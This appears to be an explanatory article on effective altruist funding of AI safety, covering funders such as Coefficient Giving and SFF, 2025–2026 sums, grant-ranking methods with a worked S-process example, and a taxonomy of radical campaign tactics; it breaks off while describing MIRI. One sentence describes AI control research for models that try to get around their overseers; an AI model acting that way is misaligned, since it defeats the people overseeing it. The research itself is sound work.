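# Effective altruist funding of AI safety, and whether funders should back radical action against AI development

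## Who funds AI safety work and how the money is divided

Donors and foundations linked to the effective altruism movement fund people who work to prevent disasters from advanced artificial intelligence. This work, known as AI safety, includes technical research on making AI systems behave as their makers and users intend. It also includes work on laws, institutions and training, which would matter more if the technical research fell short. Spending on the field was less than $10 million in 2017, and the largest funder alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Most of the money pays for research, policy work and training. Much less goes to campaigns for a halt to AI development, and people inside and outside the movement disagree about whether funders should support them, especially when campaigners blockade offices or break the law.

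### Effective altruism and its interest in AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how money and time can do the most good. An AFP explainer, carried by The Standard in October 2026, traces its roots to the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which studies how much good particular charities do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to give away at least a tenth of their income. The movement has no leader, and its three main causes are global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic risk.

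Effective altruists took up AI safety through the third cause. MacAskill and other philosophers in the movement developed longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to everyone who might live later. On this view, human extinction is far worse than the deaths it involves because it also prevents all future lives, so slightly reducing the chance of extinction can matter more than a certain benefit to people now. The specific concern about AI came from the rationalists, an overlapping online community whose best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

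A donor can support AI safety work without relying on longtermism. Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, are the field's largest donors. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna argues that competition pushes companies to develop AI as fast as they can, while managing the risks requires coordination between companies and between countries. She compares AI to nuclear power, where early accidents led the United States to regulate the industry almost out of existence. More thoughtful rules at the start, she argues, might have prevented the accidents and allowed the industry to grow. Tuna prefers to emphasize effective altruism's ideas over its label, as do several other funders, so "EA funder" here means any foundation, fund or donor adviser that gives on the movement's principles or grew out of it, whether or not it uses the name.

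*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates early funding at about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million from the effective altruism (EA) movement in 2019. The FTX Future Fund, a new offshoot of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, gave AI safety projects an estimated $32 million between February and August 2022, but closed in November when the exchange went bankrupt. Bankman-Fried, who had been the public face of EA, was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. The movement's growth stopped for several years, though Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that it is "on an up right now" (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

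### What the money buys

Some of the money goes to technical research. University grants for this work are often modest. University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports an award of $412,500 over two years to make AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) safer and more reliable. Nonprofit laboratories can use much larger grants. One such laboratory, Redwood Research, works on AI control, which means methods for using a model safely even if the model is trying to get around its overseers.

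Policy funding pays people to study and draft rules for AI, advise governments, and look for ways countries could coordinate. Coefficient Giving's AI governance *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, typically offered between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years. Open Philanthropy's grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, shows that in 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, received just under $3 million in general support, and Global Shield received $2.32 million for advocacy on catastrophic risks. Some grants are hard to classify. Another 2025 grant on the list gave the University of Illinois $615,000 to work on zero-knowledge proofs for AI audits. Such proofs would let an auditor confirm a fact about a system without seeing the secrets inside it, so the grant could count as policy work or technical research.

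Field-building means recruiting and training people, and the standard example is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS). In 2019, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave $250,000 to MATS, a student side project with five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each and accepts 4 to 7 percent of applicants. It reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, according to Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many of them would have entered the field anyway. Coefficient funds this kind of work through its programme *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*.

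Public advocacy is meant to change what voters and officials think, and ranges from explanatory videos to street protests. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, funds people who make online content about AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the second-best-known donor in the field, has listed priorities that include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches. Research alone will not produce the political support these measures need.

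### The funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. It is mainly an adviser whose staff find and investigate projects, then recommend grants for donors to fund. The chief donor is Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started in 2011. Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. Over $200 million of that came from other donors, more than twice as much as the year before, so Tuna and Moskovitz still supplied roughly four fifths. They can keep giving at this rate for a long time. Forbes India put the assets of Good Ventures at about $10 billion and Moskovitz's personal fortune at another $11 billion, after more than $4 billion of giving. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes Coefficient funds, and 43 of its 119 grantmaking staff are on AI teams, according to Manifund's *AI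 Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, also gives advice, but to many wealthy clients. It designs a giving strategy for each client, usually someone who can give at least $1 million a year, and runs some pooled funds.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 as a way to distribute Tallinn's money. It has no endowment, and outside recommenders review applications in rounds. Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026 and is providing $29.03 million of the main round's $63.13 million, with the other $34.10 million coming from Tallinn. Moskovitz thus finances most of what Coefficient recommends and nearly half of the largest SFF round to date. SFF also funds causes other than AI. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, AI received 86 percent of the year's money and biological risk 7 percent.

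Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, formerly called Polaris Ventures. Within AI, it focuses on preventing misuse, the welfare of AI systems, and cooperation between advanced systems. It finds most of its grantees through its own research and does not answer most unsolicited proposals.

For years, individuals with small projects usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017 within the Centre for Effective Altruism. It typically made grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and gave around $5–6 million a year until 2024. Its recorded giving fell to $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. The outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and policy-adjacent work. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has one full-time employee and is starting with about $0.9 million from the old fund.

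Two newer bodies serve some of the same applicants. Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, is a website where people post proposals publicly and where donors, or "regrantors" with a budget, can fund them within days. Manifund also compiles the most detailed count of the field's funders, which includes itself. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, collects money from several donors and takes advice from a panel of part-time evaluators on how to distribute it. Tallinn offered its first round $10 million on condition that others matched him, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. By October the round had grown from an expected $15–25 million to around $45 million. As of 1 November, Lightcone Commons had not published a list of grantees.

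The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is not part of the effective altruism movement. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls "AI resilience", which includes biological and cyber defence, model safety, and the effects of AI on young people. It had not named the recipients by November, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money will go to work that an EA funder would call AI safety.

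The table gives the sums and includes some smaller funders for scale. All rows except the first come from Manifund's edition of 1 November 2026, and most of the 2026 figures are estimates or targets.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, own account | $351M | over $1B | Its statement of September 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving, count of public grants | $409M | $1B | A post by a senior staff member |
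| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate; no list of grantees |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target in hiring material since withdrawn |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Stated ceiling for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation (pooled fund, Europe and Asia) | no figure | $100M | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for the first round |
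| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences (outside the movement) | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Running total, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | $10M | Estimate from a pledge over several years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Running total, extended to a full year |
| Long-Term Future Fund and successor | $1.2M | $4M | Money left when the old fund closed |

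Manifund's figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, so giving has roughly tripled in a year. Coefficient's share falls from a little over 70 percent to a little over half. Some money is counted twice because one funder grants it to another, which then grants it again, but Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to affect the totals or shares much.

Coefficient appears in two rows because the two counts measure different things. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building, up from $168 million in 2024. Manifund added up the grants on two of Coefficient's public fund pages, $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. Manifund's total includes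 policy grants, which Coefficient's description of its own total does not mention, and perhaps some grants with little to do with AI, but it omits everything Coefficient has not published. The public total also changes because Coefficient adds back-dated grants and seems to reclassify others. The second fund's 2025 figure fell by $12 million in two weeks. The true total for all of Coefficient's AI work in 2025 may well be higher than either number.

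The figures for other funders are even less certain. In its July edition, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimated Longview's 2026 giving from a running total on Longview's website, which had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Doubling the increase gives about $350 million for the year. By November the *Bulletin* had switched to a $200 million target from a page that Longview has since removed, and nobody outside Longview knows which figure is closer.

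The growth has come mostly from existing donors. The compiler of the July edition remarked that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. That may change because of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that these pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion if the company went public at its valuation of the time. (Transformer is a news outlet whose main funder is Coefficient.) Anthropic has since gone public, as Chen (2026) noted in November in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. The pledges cover philanthropy in general, and the founders may not favour AI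 safety or the existing funds. Coefficient is still planning for a wave of new money, and gives this as one reason to expand its grantees now, since an organisation needs time to hire before it can spend a large donation well.

### The largest grants of 2026

In March Berger warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff would spend their time creating new organisations. By September its AI giving was on track to reach three times the 2025 total. Coefficient committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

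A few very large grants account for much of the jump. The biggest is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will research alignment, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Coefficient Giving calls it its largest AI safety grant. Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress and tests what models can do, gets $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four. An initial $10 million goes to an institute that the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

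The first three grants total nearly $300 million, close to 30 percent of the year's roughly $1 billion. These are commitments that the recipients will spend over several years. Spread evenly, Redwood's grant is about $35 million a year and Epoch's about $23 million. In a year with many long grants, total commitments therefore overstate how much recipients will have to spend each year, and the tripling of commitments need not mean that three times as much research takes place in 2026.

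All four grants pay for research or for institutions that support it. Coefficient's call for founders, Project Tailwind, opened in September and may lead to more grants on the same scale. Its funding for a single organisation could reach $200 million or more.

### The split by kind of work

No funder publishes a full division of its AI money into research, policy, training and advocacy, so any split is an estimate. Coefficient is the best starting point because it is so large and because Berger's letter gives its spending on technical safety research, which was $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. Those sums are 27 percent of Coefficient's own total for 2024 and 45 percent for 2025, when the remaining $194 million went to security and field-building. The $157 million is 38 percent of Manifund's wider count for 2025, which includes policy. A fair guess for that year is therefore two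 fifths for technical research and three fifths for everything else. The published figures do not allow a finer split, and neither of Coefficient's totals has a separate line for public advocacy. The share for research has probably risen again in 2026, since Resolution and Redwood alone account for over a fifth of the expected billion.

A single decision can change how funding is divided within technical research. Longterm Wiki hosts a copy of an analysis that sorted Open Philanthropy's 2024 technical grants by research topic. Evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do, received two thirds of the money, and most of those grants were related to one call for proposals. The analyst admitted to errors in the sorting, but only very large errors would overturn this result. In 2025 Coefficient issued a call covering several research directions, and total technical funding more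 than tripled.

The public records have several gaps, some of them large. The Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman grants do not appear in Coefficient's grants database, so a tally from it would miss at least $240 million of 2026 money, nearly all of it for technical work. Some 2025 grants also seem to be missing, though on a smaller scale. Berger counts more than 200 technical grants for that year, while the Navigating Transformative AI Fund lists only 189 grants of every kind.

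Other funders publish less. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors to fill gaps quickly, does not publish itemised accounts. Trace, a database that Manifund built to collect the field's grants, records an estimated $47 million for the fund across all years and lists individual grants for 9 percent of that amount. *Announcing Trace* says the database includes rough guesses where funders report nothing, on the view that a marked guess is more useful than a blank. Manifund also cautions that AI software assigned most of the cause-area labels and that some may be wrong. A chart of AI safety spending by type based on such data would look much more exact than it is.

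All of these counts leave out government spending and most of the safety work that AI companies fund themselves. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that four companies spent $32 million on their safety teams in 2023, with a range from $19 million to $54 million, and the industry has grown very fast in the three years since. According to the data behind *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding for the field overtook philanthropy around 2023. The British government alone announced £100 million that year for a taskforce on advanced AI models. In October 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, committed computing time that it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. EA funders therefore provide a smaller share of all AI safety funding than their own tables suggest. Their share is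 largest where companies and governments have little reason to pay, most clearly in campaigns to stop the companies.

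## How funders choose between grants

AI safety funders turn down many proposals that would do some good. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing good proposals even as its budget grows, so that it can concentrate on its most important bets. Funders therefore have to rank grants against each other, often with little evidence about any of them. EA funders broadly share the reasoning behind these rankings, much of which comes from Open Philanthropy's early years. They differ much more in how they reach a decision, which can determine whether a contested project gets funded.

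### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy chose problems before it chose grants. Holden Karnofsky, who then led it, explained at a research event that Open Philanthropy (2017) had looked for causes that were important, neglected and tractable. A cause is important if solving it would do a great deal of good, neglected if few people and little money are going into it, and tractable if extra effort would make progress. Multiplying the three gives a rough value for an extra dollar:

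*good per extra dollar = (good from solving 1% of the problem) × (% of the problem solved by 1% more resources) × (% more resources from one extra dollar)*

The factors on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Nobody can measure the first two for AI risk, but the third can be calculated from the field's total spending. In 2017 the whole field spent about $9 million, so another $1 million increased its resources by 11 percent. Manifund expects the total to be $1.85 billion in 2026, so another $1 million would add about 0.05 percent. Neglectedness has therefore fallen by a factor of about 200, and a million dollars spent on the average project today does as much good as in 2017 only if importance and tractability together have risen by the same factor. Some rise is plausible, since researchers can now experiment on very capable models that did not exist then.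 Neglectedness also varies widely within the field, because some kinds of work can still have few donors.

### The margin and the funding bar

The three factors help funders compare whole problems, but a grantmaker has to judge what the next dollars to one organisation would achieve, which economists call their marginal value. Suppose a laboratory would spend its first $500,000 on its existing researchers' salaries and its next $500,000 on opening a second office. If another donor will cover the salaries anyway, a new grant in effect pays for the office, however good the researchers are.

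The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated applications for SFF three times, tries to consider whether a group could raise the money elsewhere. In 2024 he gave less weight to large grants for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, because he thought it could, and he wanted to save his share for groups that could not. But he thinks funders can take this too far. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025), he warns that if donors only pay for work that would otherwise collapse, an organisation does best by leaving its most valuable work unfunded and asking for help with that, while a careful organisation that secures its core work first gets less.

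A grantmaker then needs a standard to compare the marginal value against. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) asked where to set the bar for recommending a grant once staff have investigated it. The funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. (Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.) *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism* describes Open Philanthropy's approach as funding projects more cost-effective than whatever it would eventually spend its "last dollar" on. Under this approach, a funder should make a grant today if it beats that last one, and otherwise keep the money.

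The bar a grant must clear depends on the funder's guesses about the future. A funder that expects billions from new donors should lower the bar, because its last dollar will go to a less valuable grant. A funder that expects transformative AI within a few years should also lower it, since money saved for 2035 may arrive too late to matter. A rejection means only that a proposal fell short of the alternatives, and the funder may still think it is good.

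### Hits-based giving

In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy was open to funding work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail, if its expected value was high enough. He compared two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so a funder who cares only about expected value should have no preference between them.

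Karnofsky suspected that the best philanthropy consists mostly of grants that will probably fail but could do enormous good. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of the crucial early research behind the contraceptive pill. One success on that scale outweighs many failures. Foundations are also unusually free to take risks, because they have no shareholders who need a profit and no voters to persuade. Even venture capitalists, who do need a profit, expect a few investments to make up for the rest.

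If that is right, several habits usually considered prudent are mistakes. A funder who insists on strong evidence will mostly back ideas that others have already explored. One who avoids controversy would have refused to fund the development of the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky also wanted as few people as possible to decide on each grant, because a compromise among many people is likely to be defensible but not outstanding.

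Hits-based giving is hard to evaluate because almost any record fits it. A good hits-based funder expects nine in ten grants to fail, so nine failures don't distinguish it from a bad one. *How many hits does hits-based giving get* proposed a study to count the successes and offered $1,500 to whoever carried it out. Historical examples can't replace such a count, because people remember the Green Revolution and forget the foundations that took similar risks and got nothing. In a caveat that matters a good deal for AI, Karnofsky said he had picked his own examples for the size of their effects, without judging whether the effects were good.

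### Grants that can do harm

In the comparison of the two grants, the worst outcome is that the money achieves nothing. A lobbying campaign can do worse than that if it turns legislators against a bill they might have passed, and a research project can help companies build dangerous systems sooner. The calculation then needs another term:

*EV = pG − qH*

*p* is the probability of success, *G* is the good that success would do, *q* is the probability of harm, and *H* is the size of that harm. The probability that nothing happens is 1 − *p* − *q*. If the grant costs *C* dollars and the bar is *b*, the funder should pay only if (*pG* − *qH*)/*C* is greater than *b*.

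If a funder's bar is 300 deaths prevented per million dollars, the riskier of the two $1 million grants passes when it has no chance of causing harm, because it is expected to prevent 500 deaths. If it also has a 5 percent chance of backfiring and causing 5,000 deaths, its expected value drops to 500 − 250 = 250, which is below the bar. At a 10 percent chance of backfiring, the expected value is zero, and above that the grant is expected to cause more deaths than it prevents. The probability of success is 10 percent in every case, so a funder who considers only success and failure would miss these differences.

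Charitable funding also differs from venture capital in how much can be lost. An investor can lose only the stake, so a portfolio of long shots works because its gains are uncapped. The harm from a charitable grant has no such limit, and most of it falls on people who had no say in the grant. If the worst a project can do is fail, a grantmaker can reasonably fund it without a long investigation. If it can backfire, somebody has to estimate *q* and *H* first. Karnofsky recommended a similar approach, in which funders imagine the best and worst plausible cases, then use the worst to decide how cautious to be and how hard to look for counterarguments. He also ruled out deception and coercion, however large the potential success.

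Estimating a grant's potential harm is harder than estimating its benefit, partly because applicants have an incentive to describe only the benefit. After his first SFF round, Zvi wrote that the process rewarded applicants who told a clear story with no downside risks. Zvi (2024) reports in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that many applicants in the next round told that kind of story. Grantmakers will usually have to learn how a project might go wrong from someone other than the applicant.

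### Three ways to reach a decision

At Coefficient Giving, a staff member investigates a proposal and recommends it. In 2016, Cari Tuna and Karnofsky both had to approve every recommendation as well, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. In 2026, only one person besides the main investigator has to actively sign off on a typical grant. Coefficient has also shortened its investigations and cut steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its bar. It approved the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

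Coefficient's move to single sign-off fits hits-based giving, since Karnofsky had always hoped to leave decisions to whoever knew most about the subject. It fits the harm test less well, because fewer approvers means fewer people who might spot a danger the investigator missed. An investigator who has spent weeks getting excited about a project is also badly placed to look for dangers. Coefficient describes single sign-off as the norm for a typical grant, so unusual grants could still get more scrutiny.

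SFF's outside recommenders use the S-process, short for "simulation process". Applications first go to "speculation granters", who can make quick grants and whose support gets an application into the main round. In 2024 an application needed at least $10,000 of this early money to be sure of consideration. Twelve recommenders then read the applications and met three or four times for three hours. Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good the first dollars would do and how the value of further dollars declines. Jaan Tallinn and any other funders decide how much each recommender may allocate. Software then takes the recommenders in turn, each time allocating $1,000 to the applicant whose further funding that recommender values most, given what all applicants have already received.

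On Manifund, a regrantor with a budget can choose grants alone. Regrantors in the 2025 programme had at least $100,000 each for grants of roughly $5,000 to $50,000, according to Manifund (2025). The regrantor publishes an explanation for each grant, and Manifund checks only that the grant is legitimate, legal and within its mission. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* puts the programme's running total at $5.1 million over 331 grants, an average of about $15,000.

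Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) cites Timaeus, an AI safety research group, as proof that regranting works. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023 to get started, and it later merged with Resolution, which received a $160 million grant from Coefficient. Timaeus is a good sign, but Manifund picked it out of hundreds of cases, and the large grant shows Coefficient's high hopes for Resolution, which has yet to produce its results. The four regrantors also did not all decide independently. According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, Evan Hubinger funded the project first, and two of the others added money because he had. When funding decisions are public, other funders can easily copy a mistaken judgment as well as a good one.

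### A small S-process round

Suppose the funder gives two recommenders, Asha and Ben, $150,000 each to allocate between a research laboratory, a training programme and a protest campaign. The software moves $50,000 per turn instead of $1,000. The table shows how much good, in arbitrary units, each of them thinks each project would do with its first, second and third $50,000. Asha thinks the campaign would turn the public against AI safety, so she gives it negative values. Ben thinks it is the best of the three projects.

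| Applicant | Asha's values | Ben's values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 6, 2 | 7, 3, 1 | 8.5, 4.5, 1.5 |
| Training programme | 8, 4, 1 | 5, 2, 1 | 6.5, 3, 1 |
| Protest campaign | −14, −14, −14 | 12, 9, 4 | −1, −2.5, −5 |

Asha goes first and gives $50,000 to the laboratory, which she values at 10. Ben gives $50,000 to the campaign, which he values at 12. On her second turn, Asha funds the training programme, because its first $50,000 is worth 8 to her and another $50,000 for the laboratory is worth only 6. Ben gives the campaign a second $50,000, which he values at 9. Asha then gives the laboratory its second $50,000. Ben uses his last turn to give the campaign a third $50,000, which is worth 4 to him, more than anything else on the list.

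The campaign receives $150,000, the laboratory $100,000 and the training programme $50,000. Half the money goes to a project that one of the two judges considers harmful. If the judges had used the average column instead, the campaign would have received nothing and the other two projects would have received $150,000 each. Requiring both judges to approve every grant would also have excluded the campaign.

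Whether this is a flaw depends on who is right about the campaign. By Ben's numbers, the S-process achieves 40 units of good and the averaging rule only 19. By Asha's, averaging achieves 31, while the S-process does worse than making no grants at all. Her −14 has the same effect on the S-process as a zero, because the software uses only her ranking when it is her turn. After the 2021 round, one recommender proposed letting people enter negative numbers and making them highly visible to the others. Without negative numbers, even averaging offers less protection. If Asha's −14s become zeros, the campaign's averages are 6, 4.5 and 2, and it gets $100,000.

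The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says the process is designed to generally favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone is excited about. Some parts of the real process offset this preference. Recommenders can argue with each other before the allocation, one simulated recommender uses the average of everyone's curves, and the funder can adjust the final amounts. Tallinn could also have given Ben a smaller budget, but even with just $50,000, Ben would have spent it all on the campaign.

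In the 2025 results, a company called Ovelle Bio was still due to receive $667,000 after at least two recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, was recommended for $1,607,000, and all but $46,000 of that came from the three recommenders on a track devoted to freedom. The simulated average recommender gave it nothing, though this doesn't prove that most of the others opposed the grant, because the institute had already been allotted a large sum when further funding was considered. The case does show that a few supporters can secure a large grant for an applicant. The freedom track's recommenders ended up directing $13.99 million, although its announced budget was $2–4 million.

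A funding system that lets one enthusiast approve a grant will find projects that a committee would miss. It is also more exposed to the unilateralist's curse, in which the person who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the project.

### The shortage of grantmakers' time

Several funders now have more money than their staff have time to allocate. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. In spring 2026, it expected each new AI grantmaker it hired to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. It extended the application deadline because too few people had applied. It says that when it hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have directed usually goes unspent for another year.

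SFF's recommenders also have little time for each application. In 2024 each had well over 100 to read alongside other work. Zvi read most of them once and rarely spent more than an hour on the phone about even the promising ones. He felt most confident when someone he trusted was on the project or vouched for it, and admitted that this favours insiders. SFF's 2024 round distributed $19.86 million, or about $1.7 million per recommender. The 2026 main round's $63.13 million comes to more than $5 million each if SFF kept to the twelve recommenders it had planned.

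Grantmakers have limited time, which favours large grants. Two proposals might each do twice as much good per dollar as the funder's bar requires, one for $50,000 and the other for $5 million. If both take a week to investigate, the larger one does a hundred times as much good per week of work, and a sensible grantmaker will leave the smaller one in the queue indefinitely. This helps to explain why Longview, according to Manifund (2025), rarely considers grants below $200,000. It also helps to explain why regrantors are useful, since they often know the applicant already and can judge a $20,000 project in an afternoon.

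Coefficient also relies less on open calls than it used to, because it has found too few good applications for the gaps it considers most important. Its examples of missing projects included a credible scorecard for AI companies and technology for checking compliance with international agreements. Its staff now more often identify a gap themselves, find someone who could lead an organisation to fill it, and help that person start. Coefficient closed its call for AI governance proposals to free staff for this, though it would have preferred to do both. Founding an organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than answering an application, so the change worsens the shortage of staff time in the short run. It also means that Coefficient's own view of the field increasingly determines what it considers, and that people whose ideas haven't occurred to any grantmaker have one less way to propose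 them.

Other funders have taken smaller steps in the same direction. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) set up a committee that makes grants on its own initiative, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Manifund has considered building a database of everyone in AI safety and using language models to identify who should apply.

### Complaints about speed and secrecy

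Applicants complain that decisions take too long. An S-process round lasts six to eight months, and a small group can run out of money in that time. To speed things up, SFF offers speculation grants, which it says most organisations receive within a month of approval, and Coefficient uses the shorter procedure described above. Neither addresses the opposite worry, that grantmakers already decide too quickly. Zvi compared his work as a recommender to playing blitz chess, and SFF's budget has more than tripled since then.

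Someone who has been a temporary grantmaker for SFF made a sharper complaint. He could name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, so he did not see how Coefficient could be short of grantmakers. SFF recruits people for a month or two to allocate millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if such quick judgements are good enough, and that perhaps SFF should stop if they aren't.

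Coefficient replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. The organisation may want money from other donors to avoid depending on Coefficient, or the extra spending may be worthwhile but below Coefficient's bar. Coefficient may have funded it recently and lack the time to look again every few months, or may not have got to it yet. Coefficient also said that it sometimes knows something discouraging about a group that SFF funds, and wondered whether grantmakers with more time would have made the same choice. These reasons are plausible, but two of them amount to a shortage of time, which was the critic's point. Outsiders also can't tell which reason applies to which organisation. Another participant suggested that Coefficient share that information with SFF, which would take little effort and might save SFF's recommenders from guessing.

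Secrecy is harder to fix because some of it is deliberate. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that staff who had to defend every grant in public would avoid grants that were complicated to justify, so Open Philanthropy separated the decision from the public write-up and did not promise that the write-up would convince anyone. This protects unusual ideas but makes mistakes hard to learn from. One critic has argued that Coefficient would gain more from publicly explaining what went wrong with its early grant to OpenAI than from hiring more grantmakers.

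SFF publishes how much each track recommended for almost every recipient, but not the reasons, though recommenders may publish their own evaluations. Three of its twelve recommenders in 2025 stayed anonymous. Manifund's regrantors give reasons under their own names, but they grant much smaller sums. This openness can make controversial grants easier. Aidan O'Gara makes grants at Longview and also has a Manifund budget, and Manifund says one advantage is that he can fund projects Longview might not want to endorse publicly.

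## What makes an intervention radical

People call a campaign radical because of its demands, its members' behavior, or both. Funders need to separate the two. A donor who thinks a global halt to AI development would be a disaster should refuse to fund even polite lobbying for one, while a donor who only dislikes blockades has no such reason to refuse.

### Four axes

An intervention can be radical in its demand, its disruptiveness, its unlawfulness or the harm it does.

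The demand axis measures how far a goal is from current policy. A rule that companies must publish their safety tests is fairly close to existing law in some places, while an international ban on training more capable models is very far from any law in force. Goals can also be compared with current opinion, which changed much faster than policy in 2026.

Disruption is how much a tactic stops other people from doing what they had planned. An email to a legislator disrupts nobody, a march holds up traffic for a few minutes, and a blockade can keep a whole office from working.

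Whether an action is lawful is separate from how disruptive it is. A large march with police permission can close a main road, and someone who stands quietly on a pavement after a judge has banned them from it breaks the law without disturbing anyone. People who break the law openly and without violence for a political end, and accept the legal consequences, are practising civil disobedience.

The last axis is harm to people or property. A sit-in may be illegal, but it usually injures nobody and breaks nothing. Arson destroys property and can injure people, so it ranks higher on this axis, even if the same person might do both for the same cause.

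Adding the four positions into one score would be a mistake, because a draft treaty and a smashed window might get the same total even though the reasons for objecting to them have almost nothing in common.

An intervention's demands are often more or less radical than its tactics. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) presents a draft text for a worldwide moratorium on training AI above a set amount of computing power. Few technology laws have gone that far, but publishing the draft disrupted nobody. Disruptive tactics can also serve a moderate demand. Protesters could chain themselves to a laboratory's doors to demand that it publish its safety tests, and the British group Pull the Plug does something fairly close to this.

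### Seven campaign groups

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, by MIRI researcher Aaron Scher (2025), proposes an international body to monitor AI development, enforce bans on large training runs and restrict some research. Scher acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares have published a full draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It. Under the treaty, countries would help each other check that everyone was complying. MIRI mostly works through papers, talks and books. It also plans a march on Washington, but only if 100,000 people sign up,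 according to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

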